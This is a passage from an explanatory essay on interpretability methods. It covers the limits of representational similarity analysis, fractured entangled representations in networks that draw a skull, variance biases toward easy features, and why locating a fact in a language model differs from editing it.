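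RSA is more trustworthy when something limits this freedom. Braun and colleagues prove that the similarities between hidden patterns are unique among solutions that minimise the sum of all squared weights. The similarities are also unique among solutions that minimise squared activity plus squared output weights, which best withstand random noise in the weights. The extra unit makes A sensitive to this noise. If one of that unit's outgoing weights moves from 0 to 0.1, the output for "wolf" shifts by 2. Requiring accurate answers on new inputs or resistance to noisy inputs doesn't make the similarities unique.

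Training often favours small weights, which may be part of why separately trained networks resemble one another more than they have to. The two kinds of solution that each have a unique pattern of similarities can still differ from each other in that pattern, so networks with the same function may not match. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly suggest that contradictory findings about whether artificial networks see like primates could come from inferring too much about mechanism from RSA scores.

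### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same output through different kinds of training. Each network draws one picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every position also produces an image, which shows everything the unit does.

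One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to an ordinary layered form. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, the units' images are mostly symmetrical from an early layer onward, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can make the mouth taller or close one eye, while changing one in the other network distorts the skull without any clear pattern.

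Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do work that one piece could do, and entangled because changing one property disturbs others. They suspect that large language models have the same problem.

One objection is that the second network might also look orderly if we rotated its axes. Kumar and colleagues answer that its units contain fine detail that looks nothing like a skull, and that the disorder remained when they switched to the axes along which activity varies most. They also moved all the weights together in random directions. The Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways, while the other skull broke up. This test is their best answer because it doesn't depend on interpreting any single unit.

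*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. Nobody could distinguish the two networks by their pictures, but reading the units or changing the weights reveals the difference.

However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to gradient descent. Picbreeder's users chose pictures over many generations, so they favoured networks whose small mutations produced other good pictures, whereas the second network only had to match one image. The difference may therefore come from what each process rewarded, and Kumar and colleagues say that gradient descent might do better with other goals.

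Their evidence about language models is also thin. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions. But a single unreliable algorithm could also give different answers when the words change.

Two later papers suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts, but only when a network's depth and number of connections are within a narrow range. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a network alongside a second one that compresses and reconstructs its activity, and penalise the first network when its activity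 is hard to compress. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed units that better match the butterfly's symmetry.

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull paper, then tried the penalty on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. Networks often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty and weight decay, the typical run reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone. This count excludes the work of training the second network. The result is a better reason to care about internal organisation than the skull, because it connects regular activity to something the network can do. However, the penalty may speed up learning for some reason other than making activity more regular.

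### Which computations matter most?

Network C scored 0.98 against network A despite confusing dogs with wolves, because that distinction accounted for little of the variation in A's activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that ordinary training makes one feature account for more of the variation in a network's activity than another, even when the network needs both equally.

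In their simplest experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. Each feature had its own output, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs. They then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

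R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(x) − w f(x)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(x)‖²)

Here φ(x) is the layer's activity on input x minus its average, f(x) is the feature's value (also centred), and w is the vector that gives the best prediction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what this means for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

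The network used both features. Adding or subtracting a feature's vector reversed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change.

A layer with two units shows how equally important features can take up such different shares.

| | Easy feature | Hard feature |
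|---|---|---|
| Activity of its unit | 3 or −3 | 1 or −1 |
| Share of the variance | 90% | 10% |
| Outgoing weight | 1/3 | 1 |
| Effect on its own output | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |

Someone who studies the patterns as vectors will find that the easy feature dominates. Someone who studies units will probably agree, because most units in the trained network responded to the easy feature, and it usually explained more of the activity even in units with information about the hard feature. Someone who looks only at the outgoing weights in the table will conclude the opposite, because the hard feature's weight is three times as large. Multiplying the activity by the weight shows that the two features matter equally.

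The imbalance also distorts RSA. Over the four combinations of features, the two-unit layer scores 0.998 when compared with a layer that has only the easy feature's unit, and −0.44 when compared with a layer that has only the hard feature's unit. By these scores, a network that performs both tasks is nearly identical to one that can't do the hard task.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of result in trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance did not fix this.

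Simplifying a network's activity can remove a feature completely. When one network's activity was reduced to the two directions along which it varied most, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. At least four directions were needed for better-than-chance accuracy on the hard feature.

The imbalance arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. To determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true, for example, it can check for "X or Y, but not both", or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods produce different patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first and also counted all activity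 that depended on its inputs, the gap disappeared. So the share of variance attributed to a feature depends partly on whether the researcher counts the intermediate steps as part of it.

The easier feature doesn't always explain more variance. In some image networks, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. With one common training method, randomly switching off units during training slightly favoured the harder feature. Features present in 10% of examples also generally explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

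Sparse autoencoders may have the same problem, because they are trained to reconstruct activity and a feature with little variance contributes little to the reconstruction. Intervening on the network helps to confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which features to test. An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The activity contains every step of the calculation, but no one can read any of it without the key.

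Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of what the network does and checking which activity accounts for each part. In their small networks, this would quickly show that the largest signals explain only one of the two outputs. The same check would be much harder for a language model because nobody has a complete list of its behaviours.

### Where is a fact represented?

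In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for where language models store facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They added noise to the words naming the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored parts of its original activity one at a time. Restoring the activity of feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, was particularly effective at recovering the right answer. They then changed the weights of a single feed-forward block in that region, which made the model give a new answer they had chosen.

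In 2023, Hase and colleagues edited facts in many different layers and found that an edit's success was almost unrelated to where the first method had located the fact. Edits often worked well in layers where restoring activity had done little. This cast doubt on what had looked like good evidence that the fact's location had been found.

For example, suppose a small network stores a vector of three numbers for each landmark, and these numbers become the activity of three units.

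| Landmark | Units | Paris score | Rome score | Paris score after edit | Rome score after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Louvre | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the edit, the score for Paris is the activity of unit 1 and the score for Rome is the activity of unit 2. Unit 3 responds only to the Eiffel Tower and has no effect on either score. If we copy the activity of units 1 and 2 from the Colosseum's run into the Eiffel Tower's run, the answer changes to Rome. Copying the activity of unit 3 doesn't change the answer. Activity swapping therefore locates the fact in units 1 and 2.

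To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, however, we can leave those units alone and give unit 3 a weight of −1 to the score for Paris and 1 to the score for Rome. No other landmark is affected. This is an example of a rank-one edit, the type that Meng and colleagues used. It adds the product of two vectors, u and k, to a grid of weights W:

(W + ukᵀ)h = Wh + u(k · h)

Here h is the activity, k = [0, 0, 1] picks out the subject, and u = [−1, 1] is the change in the output. An edit like this can work in any layer whose activity distinguishes the subject from others, even if the original fact came from elsewhere. This may be why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between locating a fact and editing it.

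After the edit, the network outputs Rome, but the Eiffel Tower's stored vector is still [1, 0, 1], so reading that vector doesn't reveal the change. Someone who reads the units will see unit 1 active, as it is for the Louvre, and may conclude that the network still represents the tower as being in Paris. Comparing the weights from before and after the edit shows what changed, but not where the original fact was stored, because both of the weights we changed started at 0.

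We could also have changed the tower's stored vector to [0, 1, 1] and left the weights from the units to the scores unchanged. Someone reading the vector or the units would then have noticed the new fact. The network gives the same three answers after either edit.

Braun and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that, at least in linear networks, many combinations of weights and activity produce the same function. What a network does can therefore change entirely through its later layers, leaving the activity before them untouched. Activity can also change while the function stays the same. When they moved a network through different weights that all solved its task, a decoder trained on the original activity soon failed, although the network's answers hadn't changed. They warn that seeing or causing an isolated change in weights or activity may not be enough to infer what a network computes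 or how it learned it.

This also limits what we can conclude from more recent work on language models. Arora and colleagues suppressed a group of "Texas" neurons in Llama, and the model named the capitals of other states. This shows that those neurons affect the answer, but not that their weights are the best place to edit a fact about Texas. Other neurons may also contribute. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contributions of others, which makes that feature look like the only cause.

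If Kumar and colleagues are right about fractured representations, a model may use separate mechanisms for the same fact in different contexts. An edit could then change its answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" without changing the directions it gives a tourist to the tower. Testing an edit with both kinds of question is therefore more informative than rephrasing the first question.
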